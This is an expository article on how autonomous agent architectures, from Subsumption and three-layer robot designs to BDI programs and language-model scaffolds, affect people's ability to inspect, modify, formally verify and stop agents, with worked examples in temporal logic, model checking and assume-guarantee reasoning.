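# How the architecture of autonomous agents affects their inspection, modification, verification and control

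## What an agent architecture is, and what inspection, modification and verification require

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a robot that finds its own way round a warehouse and a program that reads a bug report, edits the code and runs the tests. An agent architecture is the set of constraints on how an agent's software divides into parts and how the parts communicate. These constraints affect how easily people can find out why an agent acted as it did, change it, prove things about it or stop it.

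The definition comes from robotics. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat noted that there was no consensus on what "architecture" meant for software and settled on "a set of constraints on the structure of a software system". So an architecture consists largely of what it rules out. For example, an engineer who wants to cap a robot's speed can do so in one place if all motor commands pass through one component, but she has to check every component if any of them can write to the motors directly.

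An architecture is also distinct from the agents people build on it. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) gives the example of Rosie, an agent built on the architecture Soar. Rosie has a perceptual system, but Soar has no real one for physical sensors. The review adds that publications often lack the detail to show whether an ability comes from the architecture or from code written for one application. Claims about safety need the same caution, because one agent's good behavior is weak evidence that the architecture produced that behavior.

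### The main families

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a mobile robot's software into a sensing system, a planner and an execution system. In this sense-plan-act design, information flows one way. The sensing system turns sensor readings into a model of the world, the planner uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and the execution system carries out the plan. Gat describes two weaknesses of this design. The world may change while the planner is working, and if one step has an unexpected outcome, later steps can run in the wrong circumstances.

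A reactive architecture selects each action from the current input alone. Rodney Brooks's Subsumption architecture of 1986 comes close. It consists of small finite state machines joined by "wires", and one part influences another by overriding the value on a wire. A robot built this way stores little information that could go out of date, but it depends heavily on its current sensor readings, and an ultrasonic sensor can miss a wall that reflects the pulse away at an angle.

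Layered architectures group components by time scale and level of detail. The common three-layer version has a feedback controller that continuously turns sensor readings into motor commands, a sequencer that selects which behaviour the controller runs, and a slower deliberative component that plans. This division follows from how each part stores information about the past and the future.

In a BDI agent, the programmer explicitly writes down beliefs, desires and intentions. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines beliefs as the agent's possibly incomplete or wrong information about itself and its surroundings, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. All three are data structures in a program, connected by rules that specify which steps to carry out for a given goal and set of beliefs.

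An end-to-end policy is one trained network that maps sensor input to actions without hand-defined intermediate results, so it has no designated variable that records, for example, whether a pedestrian is ahead. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that the autonomous vehicle industry adopted monolithic end-to-end designs very early and that developers are now gradually moving towards modular ones. The architecture he proposes is modular.

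A language model agent connects a language model to tools and memory through ordinary software, the scaffold, which runs the model in a loop. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to supply it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) represents the agent at time t as a pair, the model's parameters θ and the scaffold Σ, which together determine the agent's behaviour. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) lists the parts of a coding agent's scaffold as the control loop, the tool definitions, the management of stored state and the strategy for choosing what text the model receives. In the common ReAct loop, the model writes a thought and requests an action, and the scaffold performs the action and returns the result to the model as an observation.

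Real systems mix these families. A layered robot may have a BDI agent at the top and trained networks for vision lower down.

### Inspecting, modifying, verifying and controlling

An engineer may want several different things from an agent's structure, and an architecture that helps with one may do little for another.

Inspecting an agent means finding out what it did and why. Fisher and colleagues observe that people typically care about what ordinary software does and when, but often also need to know why when software makes its own decisions. A log of actions does not establish the reason, and Rombaut criticises studies of coding agents that rely only on such logs. If successful runs are shorter, for example, the logs cannot show whether the scaffold enforces an early stop, searches efficiently or has a small budget of steps. Reading the scaffold's source code can settle that question,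 but not questions whose answers lie in the model's parameters.

Modifying an agent, as the term is used here, means changing one behaviour and knowing what else changes with it. An agent can perform well and still be hard to modify in this way. Gat describes two small robots, Tooth and Rocky III, that fetched objects in many dozens of trials without failing. Nobody could give them a different task without rewriting their control program.

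Verifying an agent means showing that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, in every case the analysis covers. The result applies to only one version of the software. After a modification, somebody has to repeat the analysis or at least show that the change could not have affected the result.

Control here means people's ability to limit, redirect or stop an agent, and is unrelated to the feedback controller. Gat mentions a "running researcher syndrome" among users of sense-plan-act robots, who had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop after it took a wrong turn. They didn't need to understand the planner to press the button, but they had to be close enough and quick enough to reach it. Even an agent that keeps a perfect record of its reasons can act faster than anyone can intervene.

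### Specifications in temporal logic

Verification needs a notation for behaviour over time, which temporal logic provides. Its two core operators are □ ("always") and ◊ ("eventually"). □p is true of a run if p holds now and at every later moment, and ◊p is true if p holds now or at some later moment. The operators are also written G and F, respectively.

For a delivery robot, □¬collision states that no collision ever happens, and ◊delivered states that the parcel arrives at some point. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) call formulas like the first safety properties ("nothing bad happens") and formulas like the second liveness properties ("something good happens"). A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies □¬collision but not ◊delivered, so a useful specification usually contains both kinds. Sifakis similarly divides an agent's goals into invariant goals, which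 the agent must respect continuously, and transient goals, which it can reach and set aside.

The formula □(stop_pressed → ◊halted) combines the operators to state that whenever someone presses the stop button, the robot eventually halts. It sets no deadline, so a robot that halts an hour later satisfies it. Specifying a halt within half a second requires a logic with explicit time.

A related distinction for control is between requiring that a system will return to its start state and requiring that it can always do so. The second requires only one possible path back from each state the system can reach. Clarke and colleagues point out that linear temporal logic, which describes single runs, cannot express this second requirement. Branching-time logic can, because its formulas distinguish what happens in all possible futures from what happens in at least one.

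### Testing, proof, model checking and monitoring

Testing puts the agent in chosen situations, real or simulated, and compares its behaviour with what the tester expects. Each test covers one run, so an agent whose behaviour depends on the order in which messages arrive can pass a thousand tests and still fail on an untested order. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, conclude that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots are correct, and they survey mathematical methods that can supplement them.

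One of these is proof, in which a person, usually with software that automates many of the steps, derives the specification from a description of the system by rules of logic. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which matters for quantities such as speed and distance. Luckcuck and colleagues describe work that used a logic for both discrete decisions and continuous motion to prove that a model of a ground robot keeps its distance from moving obstacles. The drawback is that proofs can take a lot of labour. Clarke and colleagues recall that in the early days of program verification, people constructed proofs by hand, and even a short program might need a long proof.

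Model checking replaces the proof with a search. The engineer supplies a formula and a finite-state system, or a finite-state model of a system, and the software automatically determines whether the formula holds. For □¬bad, it can start from the initial state and follow every possible transition, recording the states it visits. If it runs out of new states without reaching a bad one, the formula holds. If it reaches a bad state, the path to that state is a counterexample, which the engineer can replay to find the fault.

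Checking eventual properties requires a different search, which works backwards. For example, a robot might have three possible states just after someone has pressed the stop button: moving, braking and halted. Moving leads to braking. Braking leads to halted or, on a wet floor, back to braking. Halted leads only to itself. To find the states from which a halt is inevitable, the checker starts with the set {halted} and adds any state whose successors are all already in the set. Braking does not qualify because it can lead back to itself, and moving does not qualify because it leads to braking. The set therefore stops growing and the property fails, with a robot that brakes for ever as the counterexample. If the engineer assumes that the floor always grips and deletes the transition from braking to itself, the checker adds braking in the next round and moving in the round after that, and the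 property holds. The search takes at most one more round than there are states, including the last round, in which nothing changes.

A runtime monitor compares a running agent with a specification and reports or blocks violations. Luckcuck and colleagues note that if a monitor can restrict a robot to safe behaviour, engineers need to verify only the monitor, but that capturing all unsafe situations in advance is extremely difficult. A monitor can detect a breach of the temporal operator "always" from a single violation, but no finite period of observation can show that "eventually" has failed, because the awaited event might still occur. In practice, the engineer adds a deadline.

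### How the number of states grows

Model checking visits states, so the computation it needs depends on how many there are. The number grows quickly when components run side by side, because a joint state records the state of every component at one moment. Three components with 10 states each can have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 joint states, and six can have 1,000,000. In general, n components with m states each can have mⁿ. Clarke and colleagues describe this growth, known as state explosion, as the major problem in model checking. Data also increases the number of states, and a 32-bit counter alone has about 4.3 billion.

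These figures are upper limits. Communication between components makes some combinations unreachable, and checkers can represent large sets of states compactly. Clarke and colleagues estimate that a checker that lists states individually may be adequate for up to about a million states, which the six small components already reach.

One remedy is abstraction, in which the engineer leaves out detail that does not affect the property. An architecture can make this easier by separating decisions from continuous motion. In the layered systems that Fisher and colleagues consider, the decision-making agent rarely if ever works with exact sensor values. It receives alerts about whether a value has crossed a threshold, so its choices form a discrete space that a model checker can explore. Fisher and colleagues leave the continuous control beneath the agent to mathematical analysis and simulation,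 and the hardware to tests in real environments.

The other remedy is to check the components one at a time. In *Automating Compositional Verification*, Giannakopoulou recommends using a system's natural decomposition into components to break up the task. The architecture determines that decomposition.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Components rarely satisfy an interesting property alone. Wang (2009), in *Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, illustrates this with Peterson's algorithm, a protocol that keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. Neither process ensures this on its own. Each does its part only if the other behaves in a certain way, so checking one separately requires a description of the other.

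Assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, makes that description explicit. For each component the engineer states an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that the component meets if the assumption is true. The basic rule concerns two components, M₁ and M₂. If M₁ meets guarantee G whenever assumption A holds, and M₂ ensures A, then M₁ and M₂ together meet G. In symbols:

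M₁ ‖ A ⊨ G and M₂ ⊨ A, therefore M₁ ‖ M₂ ⊨ G

The sign ‖ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". Many authors write the first premise as a triple, ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩.

Suppose M₁ drives a robot's wheels, M₂ moves its arm, and G requires that the wheels never turn while the arm is out. When M₂ sends a request, M₁ stops the wheels, acknowledges the request, and keeps the wheels still until M₂ reports that the arm is back in. The assumption A is that the arm starts retracted, never extends before an acknowledgement, and is reported as back in only when it is. An engineer can check that M₁ satisfies G if A holds, and separately check that M₂ satisfies A, without looking at the other component in either case. If a supplier later replaces the arm's software, only the second check needs repeating, as long as A and the messages stay the same.

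*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives a short argument for the rule in the case of communicating programs. If a run of M₁ and M₂ together violated G, A would permit M₂'s part of that run, because M₂ satisfies A. The same violation could then occur when M₁ runs with A, which the first premise rules out. The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G, some assumption A makes the rule work, since A can always be M₂ itself.

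That choice saves no work, because it brings back the full joint state space. Checking takes less work when A is much smaller than M₂. If each component has 1,000 states, checking them together may involve a million joint states; with an assumption of 10 states, each of the two checks involves roughly 10,000. Finding such an assumption is the hard part, and *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, by Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, describes the human input it requires as non-trivial. M₁ fails its check if A is too weak, and M₂ fails if A demands too much. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes a "weakest assumption" between these extremes, which characterises all the surroundings in which M₁ meets its guarantee.

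The architecture affects how simple an assumption about a component can be. The assumption can be short if two components exchange only three kinds of message, but if they freely read and overwrite each other's variables, there may be none much simpler than the component it describes. The basic rule also works in one direction only, so pairs of components that rely on each other's guarantees need further conditions.

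### What a guarantee covers

Successful verification establishes that a particular model satisfies a particular specification under stated assumptions. The system can still fail if the model doesn't match it, the specification is wrong or incomplete, or an assumption doesn't hold.

The specification may omit a requirement, and verification can check only requirements that have been stated and formalised. *Model Checking: The Interval Way* (2019) calls this limit the coverage problem. For example, a proof that the delivery robot never collides with anything does not show whether it will drop the parcel.

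The model may differ from the system. Many model checkers work on an engineer's simplified description, which may omit a fault in the real program. Fisher and colleagues avoid this problem by running the checker on the agent's own program. But no one has an exact model of the physical world, so they limit their claims to the agent's decisions. They verify that the agent never chooses an action that it believes will lead to something bad, but they do not guarantee what the action then does in the world.

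The assumptions may be false where the agent operates. The checker correctly concludes that the braking robot above always halts if the floor grips, but the robot may slide on a wet floor. Some assumptions can be checked while the robot runs. Luckcuck and colleagues describe runtime monitors, generated automatically from a verified model, that look for mismatches between the model and the real world. Such a monitor can detect that the robot has left the conditions for which the proof holds, but someone still has to decide in advance what the robot should do then.

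## Separating sensing, deliberation and action into layers

A sense-plan-act robot relies on the world still matching its plan while it carries the plan out, but nothing in its software checks this. Layered architectures came out of attempts to remove that reliance. Their designers disagreed about how much information a robot should store about its surroundings.

### One cycle of sense-plan-act

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to an office round a corner. It scans the corridor with sonar and builds a map that shows a clear path. The planner searches the map for twenty seconds and returns three steps: drive six metres, turn left 90 degrees, drive four metres. The execution system performs the steps in order, and the robot updates its map only when the next cycle begins.

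The plan can be wrong before the first step starts, because someone may park a trolley in the corridor during the twenty seconds of planning. A faster planner would shorten this delay, but the robot would still drive ten metres on an old map. Even if the corridor stays clear, a wheel may slip, so that the robot turns 70 degrees instead of 90. The execution system carries out the remaining steps anyway. After four metres the robot is about 1.4 metres off its line, which is far enough to hit a wall in many corridors.

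Gat traces both failures to stored information that no longer matches the world. The map describes the corridor as it was. The plan contains predictions, and the program counter, which marks the execution system's next step, does too, though less obviously. Once the counter reaches the last step, the robot acts as if the turn had succeeded.

Slow planning was less of a problem for early robots than it would be for a robot in a busy office, because their surroundings were mostly static. According to *Intelligence Without Reason*, this was true of Shakey, the best known mobile robot of the late 1960s, and of later machines such as Hilare, all of which used large computers outside the robot.

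Sense-plan-act also makes a robot easier to inspect. The map and the plan exist as data before it moves, so a person can read the plan and reject it.

### Subsumption and the case against internal models

Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the software by behaviour instead. Each layer connects sensing to action and adds a level of competence. Brooks listed eight levels, from avoiding contact with objects, through wandering, exploring and map-building, to reasoning about how objects behave. The engineer builds and debugs the lowest layer, leaves it running, then adds the next.

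For example, the lowest layer might have one small state machine that turns sonar readings into a heading away from obstacles, and a second that steers to that heading. A wandering layer can choose a new heading every few seconds and replace the one on the wire between the two machines, while the lower layer keeps running. An override at a machine's input is called suppression, and one at its output is called inhibition. The 1985 memo demonstrated the system on a detailed simulation of a robot, and the journal version, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), reports a real robot wandering around a laboratory.

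The slogan for storing so little was "The world is its own best model." A robot that reads its sonar many times a second and has no plan to follow has no special difficulty with the trolley in the corridor. Early results in navigation supported this view. Gat recalls Subsumption robots moving quickly around the lab while sense-plan-act robots were still planning. He also points out that the 1986 paper was less radical than its reputation. It presented layers as compatible with the traditional division because no single decomposition has to cover everything the robot perceives and does. The break with plans appears in the details of the examples and in Brooks's later work.

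Inspection is harder in a behavior-based robot. Brooks explains in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* that planners and learners do not appear as modules, although an observer can see the complete system plan and learn. An engineer who wants to know why the robot turned left can read the signal on every wire but may find no stored goal or plan that explains the turn.

### Why small changes spread

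The more damaging criticism came from engineers who tried to use the architecture. Gat quotes Ralph Hartley, who published *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* with Frank Pipitone in 1991. Hartley's main complaint was that Subsumption is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal functions of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently. A small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can force a redesign of the whole controller.

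For example, if an engineer merges the two machines in the wandering robot's lowest layer into one, obstacle avoidance works exactly as before, but the merge removes the wire between them, which the wandering layer used. The architecture does not separate the signals that other layers may use from those that are private to a layer.

Verification is harder when one layer can replace another's signals. An engineer might prove that the lowest layer never steers towards a detected obstacle, but the result holds for the whole agent only if no other layer overrides the lowest one at the wrong moment. Each new layer can break that condition, so engineers have to recheck the result whenever they add one.

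Brooks's remedy was to reduce direct communication and let behaviours "communicate through the world", each reacting to what the others had done. Hartley found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. He also objected that the ranking of behaviours was sometimes artificial, and that the low level sometimes ought to override the high one. This matters for control because an engineer who wants a fixed limit on speed or distance does not want later layers to suppress it. Gat criticises Subsumption only as an engineering method and does not assess it as a model of human intelligence.

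### Herbert, Tooth and Rocky III

The most capable Subsumption robot was Herbert, which looked for soda cans in an office and was meant to bring them back. Gat found no record of Herbert completing the whole task flawlessly. The robot Tooth, finished in 1989, measured 30 by 20 centimetres and had two 8-bit processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. Rocky III did a similar task outdoors a year later with the same control method.

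Tooth and Rocky III also had layers, but their higher layers gave input or advice to the lower layers instead of replacing the lower layers' results. In the corridor example, a higher layer would suggest a heading, and the avoidance layer would take it into account when steering. An engineer can then rewrite the avoidance layer's internals as long as the layer still accepts suggestions in the same form.

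This difference may not be why Tooth and Rocky III ran many dozens of trials without failing. Gat warns that Herbert was much more ambitious, since it located cans with a structured-light vision system. The robots differed in task, sensors and interfaces between layers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the architecture. Dozens of successes also do not establish a very low failure rate. A robot with a one in twenty chance of failing each trial has nearly a 5 per cent chance of completing sixty independent trials without a failure.

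Even a reliable robot could not change tasks unless designers rewrote its control program, because the sequence of search, pick up and return was part of that program. To make a robot taskable, designers had to move that sequence into a separate component.

### The three-layer architecture

At least three groups developed such a component more or less independently at about the same time. Gat's version was ATLANTIS. Another was 3T, which Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (1997). They cover eight years of development and stress that the description languages of its three levels are compatible with one another. The table uses Gat's names for the parts.

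| | Controller | Sequencer | Deliberator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor readings, plus the choice of behaviour and its parameters | The current situation, reports of failure, and plans or answers from the deliberator | A goal or a query, plus a model such as a map |
| Outputs | Motor commands and reports of failure | The behaviour to run next and its parameters | Plans or answers to queries |
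| Time limit | A short fixed bound on every iteration | Quick compared with changes in the surroundings, so usually no search | None, and the robot may change behaviour several times before a result arrives |
| Stored information | None, or short-lived | Memory of the past | Predictions of the future |

The last row gives Gat's reason for using three layers. A robot without memory loses track of a wall as soon as its sonar stops detecting it. But memory can be wrong, and predictions can be wrong in additional ways, so Gat separates programs by what they store and lets the more reliable ones run without waiting for the others. Abstraction helps by limiting what each layer represents to things the robot can reliably track or predict.

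Gat bases these rules on experience of which algorithms worked on robots, and does not claim to have derived them from theory. He also designed one of the architectures himself. The boundaries between layers depend on speed as well. If the planner were fast enough, or the world changed slowly enough, the controller could contain the planner, and the result would be equivalent to sense-plan-act.

### Rules for the controller

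The controller runs feedback loops for tasks such as following a wall or driving to a point while avoiding collisions. Gat sets four rules for the controller, and each makes part of an engineer's work easier.

Every iteration of the controller must finish within a fixed time and a fixed amount of memory, which makes deadlines easier to verify. If an iteration takes at most 50 milliseconds, a stop signal that arrives just after one reading may go unread for up to 50 milliseconds, and the command may take another 50 to reach the brakes. If the brakes need 300 milliseconds to stop the robot, it halts within 400, however long the deliberator takes. This holds only if the layers run as separate processes and a busy deliberator cannot take processor time from the controller.

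Gat recommends that the controller avoid storing information, and that anything it does need to store expire after a bounded time, which limits how long an error in it can last. The rule also shortens an investigation, because if nothing survives for more than three seconds, the last three seconds of sensor readings and instructions are enough to reproduce a motor command. Gat makes an exception for filters, which smooth noisy readings and may depend on older ones.

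A behaviour must also respond continuously to the information it stores, so that a small change in a stored value cannot cause a jump in the motor command. Abrupt switches belong in the sequencer. An engineer can then analyse each behaviour with the mathematics of continuous control and examine the switches separately. The switches still need examining because switching between two controllers that each work well alone can cause problems.

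The remaining rule is that algorithms should always detect their own failures, since Gat considers it impossible to write algorithms that never fail on real robots. The controller reports the failure, and the sequencer or deliberator chooses a recovery. An engineer has a better chance of verifying that a robot either follows a wall or reports that it has stopped following it than of verifying that it always follows the wall. Even the weaker guarantee is hard to establish, because a behaviour has to detect the failure with the same imperfect sensors that may have caused it.

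Gat's robot Alfred, which had a ring of twelve sonars, illustrates these rules. When it followed a wall, its software rejected any reading much greater than the last known distance, because such a reading usually meant that the sound had bounced away or that the robot was passing an open door. The robot then kept the heading it had at its last valid reading. It stopped after two metres without a valid reading, so it could continue when the sonar briefly lost the wall but could not travel far on a wrong estimate of where the wall was.

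A short safety program ran continuously in the controller. It checked first for a collision, which made the robot back up, then for a nearby obstacle, which made it stop, and then for a more distant one, which made it slow down. The robot slowed as soon as it detected an obstacle but sped up again only after several clear readings in a row, so an occasional missed echo did little harm. A person can read such a program in full and test every branch.

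Alfred's code did not always follow the rules either. The response to a collision belonged in the sequencer but was put in the controller, because by the time the robot detected a collision from its motor current, mechanical stress had built up in the drive, and the robot could relieve it by backing up quickly. The wandering behaviour was also written in the controller's language, although it stored information and switched abruptly. Gat had designed that language, ALFA, to enforce the controller's rules, but it could express any algorithm and made some legitimate things difficult. He later replaced it with C or Lisp and "a little self-discipline". A component labelled "controller" on a diagram may therefore contain code that breaks the rules, and anyone who relies on those rules in a proof has to check the code.

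### The sequencer and the deliberator

Gat prefers a sequencer that uses conditional sequencing, in which the program contains instructions for responding to unexpected outcomes and for managing several tasks at once. For example, Alfred's program for leaving an office tried three possible door positions in turn, moving on to the next if Alfred had not got out within a time limit. A sequencer that only ran behaviours in a fixed order would repeat the mistake of sense-plan-act. Another alternative is to list every state the robot could be in and store the right behaviour for each, but Gat objects that a robot often cannot tell which state it is in, and that the list ignores the robot's history.

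The choice of language for the sequencer affects verification. RAPs, the language used in 3T, is restricted enough that an automated planner can use it to represent plans. Gat's ESL extends Lisp, which makes it more convenient and easier to extend but, as he acknowledges, harder to analyse. A more expressive language lets programmers handle more contingencies, but a verifier must then cover more possible programs.

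The architecture does not limit the algorithms the deliberator can use. In 3T, the deliberator produces plans for the sequencer to execute. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in control and sends the deliberator specific queries, though it can also request a complete plan. Gat's language was to support this arrangement in spacecraft software of the kind that became NASA's Remote Agent. In both designs, a late or mistaken answer reaches the motors only through the sequencer and the controller, so an engineer can replace the planner without changing the feedback loops. A wrong plan can still make the robot do the wrong thing, such as going to the wrong office while the controller avoids obstacles along the way.

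The robot Alfred gives some idea of the practical benefit of separating layers. At a robot contest in 1993, it came second in the office escape and was the only robot to complete the other event, finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. Its basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines of code, and one person wrote all the contest-specific software in three days. The deliberator used simple exhaustive search, which was feasible because the maze was small. But Alfred had a complete map of the maze, and someone had to tell it when a coffeepot was near because it could not detect one. This is good evidence that one set of layers can serve two tasks, but nobody measured how long the same changes would have taken in another architecture or proved any properties of the software.

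### Deriving the layers from one problem

In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) try to give layering a mathematical basis. They start from the single problem of finding a rule for choosing a robot's inputs so that its run satisfies a temporal logic formula, its motion obeys the laws of physics, and its position and inputs stay within set limits. In their example, a wheeled robot must visit a small circle at the centre of a square and then the upper right corner, which they write as F(centre ∧ F corner).

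This problem is usually too hard to solve whole, so each layer gets its own version of the robot's motion, and the requirement that these versions agree is then relaxed. The top layer works on a grid and finds a list of cells that satisfies the formula. The middle layer plans a path through those cells using a simplified model of the robot. The bottom layer follows the path using the robot's real dynamics. These layers do not match Gat's one for one, since the middle layer plans ahead and would count as deliberative in his scheme.

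Relaxing the agreement between layers creates errors that need a bound. In the example, the square runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The bottom layer is guaranteed to stay within 0.05 of the planned path, so the planner keeps that path between −0.95 and 0.95. This is assume-guarantee reasoning between layers. Matni and colleagues acknowledge that widely used tracking controllers typically lack such a bound.

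One of their theorems shows how to carry a safety result from a simple model to a full robot. Let h(q) measure how safe position q is, for example the distance to an obstacle minus the radius that the robot must keep clear, so that h ≥ 0 means safe. The planning layer picks a velocity at which h falls no faster than a rate α allows, that is, dh/dt ≥ −αh. The robot can then approach the obstacle but must slow down as it gets closer. The real robot doesn't reach that velocity at once. Suppose its velocity error e shrinks at least as fast as

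‖e(t)‖ ≤ M‖e(0)‖exp(−λt),

where λ is the tracking rate and M a constant. If λ > α and the robot starts with enough margin, it stays safe for ever. With K as the greatest rate at which h can change with position, enough margin means

h(q(0)) ≥ KM‖e(0)‖ / (λ − α).

This is because the error can lower dh/dt by at most K‖e(t)‖. Adding up this loss over all time, and allowing for the slowdown near the obstacle, gives the right-hand side of the condition. For K = M = 1, α = 1 per second and an initial error of 0.4 metres per second, the robot needs a margin of 0.1 metres if λ = 5 and 0.8 metres if λ = 1.5. The theorem gives no guarantee if λ ≤ α.

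This helps verification as well as performance. An engineer can prove safety once for the simple model and then show, for each robot, only that its controller tracks velocities fast enough. Matni and colleagues describe experiments in which a drone and a four-legged robot followed safe velocities from the same simple model, despite their very different dynamics. Replacing a motor controller would require rechecking λ and M but not the planning layer.

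The proof leaves out sensor error, model error and noise, and assumes that the layers run and communicate fast enough. The tracking rate, λ, may also be hard to determine. One experiment used a commercial robot arm with a proprietary built-in controller that the researchers could not access. In such a case an engineer has to estimate λ from tests, and the proof then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. For a full-size truck, the researchers added a term to the safety condition to account for differences between the simple model and the vehicle. The truck's existing cruise controller violated the required distance and led to a collision, while the version with the safety condition stayed safe.

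In another experiment, a four-legged robot walked on stepping stones. When both the planning and control layers enforced the safety condition, the robot did not miss a stone in 140 steps. It failed five times when only the control layer enforced the condition and six times when only the planning layer did. This supports enforcing an important limit in more than one layer. It does not show whether layered software is better than unlayered software, because all three versions had layers.

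### Gains in performance

The other half of the theory concerns performance. On a long journey, for example, aircraft are fast but stop only at airports, while walking is slow but can end at any door, so a traveller who combines them gets most of the speed of one and the precision of the other. Matni and colleagues measure how close a design comes to having both with a number σ, the largest amount by which the best compromise falls short of what is attainable on any single criterion. In a simplified model with two objectives, they prove that σ is zero when the two layers share no components and can grow as the layers share more. The theorem does not cover whether anyone can check the design.

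One of their supporting studies is more relevant to verification. People steered along a winding trail in a video game while a motor shook the wheel to imitate bumps. Their error with bends and bumps together was similar to the sum of their errors with each alone, which suggested to the researchers that trail-planning and reflexes could be analysed separately. However, the correlation was only 0.57, and software layers may interact in ways that human nerves and muscles do not.

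Matni and colleagues say that they have no quantitative tools for deciding how many layers a system should have or what the layers should exchange. They add that each layer uses its own model of the robot, and that the mathematics connecting these models makes formal guarantees "daunting" to establish. Layering makes each part easier to analyse, but the links between the parts must also be verified.

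### Layers around a shared knowledge base

Sifakis's 2026 reference architecture divides the agent differently. A perception module turns raw data into a description of the world. A reactive module predicts what could happen, chooses goals and plans for them. A proactive module monitors the agent's condition. If a car's battery falls below 15 per cent, for instance, the proactive module compares the available charging stations and passes the chosen one to the reactive module as a goal. All three modules read and update a shared knowledge base, which holds the goals, the rules and the current description of the world.

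The reactive module builds a tree of the agent's possible actions and the responses of the surroundings, so it is not reactive in the sense used for Subsumption. Sifakis notes that the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. In Gat's scheme, this work belongs in the deliberator, where it does not hold up urgent actions. The reference architecture does not prescribe an implementation, so an engineer who builds it has to add time limits to keep a slow prediction from delaying the brakes.

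The knowledge base gives inspectors a place to look up the agent's goals and the rules it was applying, which Subsumption lacks. Sifakis argues that checking some properties requires this access. For example, to tell whether an agent knowingly broke a rule, inspectors must find out whether it had the rule. He offers no proof or experiment showing that the architecture makes an agent easier to verify, and he describes using explicit knowledge to compensate for weak safety guarantees as a potential avenue, not a proven solution.

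Letting every module update every entry may make some proofs harder, because assume-guarantee reasoning needs short assumptions and unrestricted updates tend to lengthen them. An engineer could keep the assumptions short by limiting which entries each module may change, for example by letting only the perception module change an obstacle's recorded position.

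## Explicit beliefs, goals and plans that can be model checked

In Sifakis's architecture, every module can update the knowledge base at any time. A BDI agent instead changes its beliefs and goals in a fixed cycle, using plans a programmer wrote in advance. This makes a small agent's decisions regular enough for a model checker to explore all of them.

### How a BDI program runs

A belief in a BDI program is an entry in a store, such as battery_low. "The agent believes the battery is low" means only that the entry is there, or that the program's rules can derive it from other entries.

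The agent repeats one cycle. It takes in percepts (reports from its sensors) and any messages from other agents, and adds or removes beliefs to match. Each change in belief and each new goal counts as an event. The agent then looks for a plan that fits an event, and carries out the next step of a plan it has already adopted.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, program their agents in a BDI language called Gwendolen. A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. In that style, a rule for the delivery robot might be:

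`+!deliver : {B have_parcel, ~B battery_low} <- +!at_office, release_parcel, +delivered`

The sign +! adds a goal, and + alone adds a belief. Acquiring the goal "deliver" triggers the plan. The guard then requires that the robot believes it has the parcel and does not believe that its battery is low. If both conditions hold, the body becomes an intention, stored as a stack of steps. The first step adds the goal of being at the office, which triggers another plan for driving there. Once the robot has achieved that goal, it passes release_parcel to the software that controls the gripper. Finally, it adds the belief that it has delivered the parcel.

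If the battery is low, this plan does not apply, and the programmer needs another for that case. She can add it without editing the first, which makes the program easy to extend. But two plans may respond to events that occur close together, and she may not foresee how they interact.

In the last step of the example, the plan adds the belief that the robot has delivered the parcel, even though no sensor has confirmed that the parcel left the gripper.

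### From sensor values to percepts

BDI agents receive threshold alerts instead of exact sensor values. Dennis and colleagues produce these alerts with a component called an abstraction engine. In their satellite, each thruster has two fuel lines. When the pressure in a thruster's output line falls below 1, the abstraction engine adds the belief that the thruster is broken. The agent then requests a change of fuel line, and the abstraction engine translates the request into valve settings.

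This arrangement gives the agent a short list of possible inputs. An engineer finds them by searching the abstraction engine's code for every place that adds or removes a belief the agent can see. Dennis and colleagues did this by hand and want to automate it so that nobody overlooks an input.

The model checker, AJPF, then runs the agent's actual program. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, and AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a virtual machine that can return to earlier points in a run. Whenever the agent acts, the test environment gives it a random set of percepts. AJPF follows the run that results from one possible set, then goes back and does the same for the others. The engineer does not have to model how the world produces the percepts.

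Dennis gives a minimal example in a later paper, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*. A robot has one plan to stop when it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path when it believes there is a path. If the programmer has given path-following the higher priority, the robot behaves correctly in three of the four possible combinations of percepts, but drives on when it perceives both an obstacle and a path. Dennis describes mistakes about simultaneous events as typical of what the method finds.

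The number of cases grows quickly. Three true-or-false percepts can form 2³ = 8 sets. If a new set arrives at each of five steps, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible input sequences. A fourth percept raises the number to 16⁵ = 1,048,576.

If two sequences leave the agent with the same beliefs, goals and intentions, and the specification does not distinguish between them, AJPF needs to continue from that point only once. This avoids much of the computation for an agent that soon discards what it perceived, but little for one that records everything.

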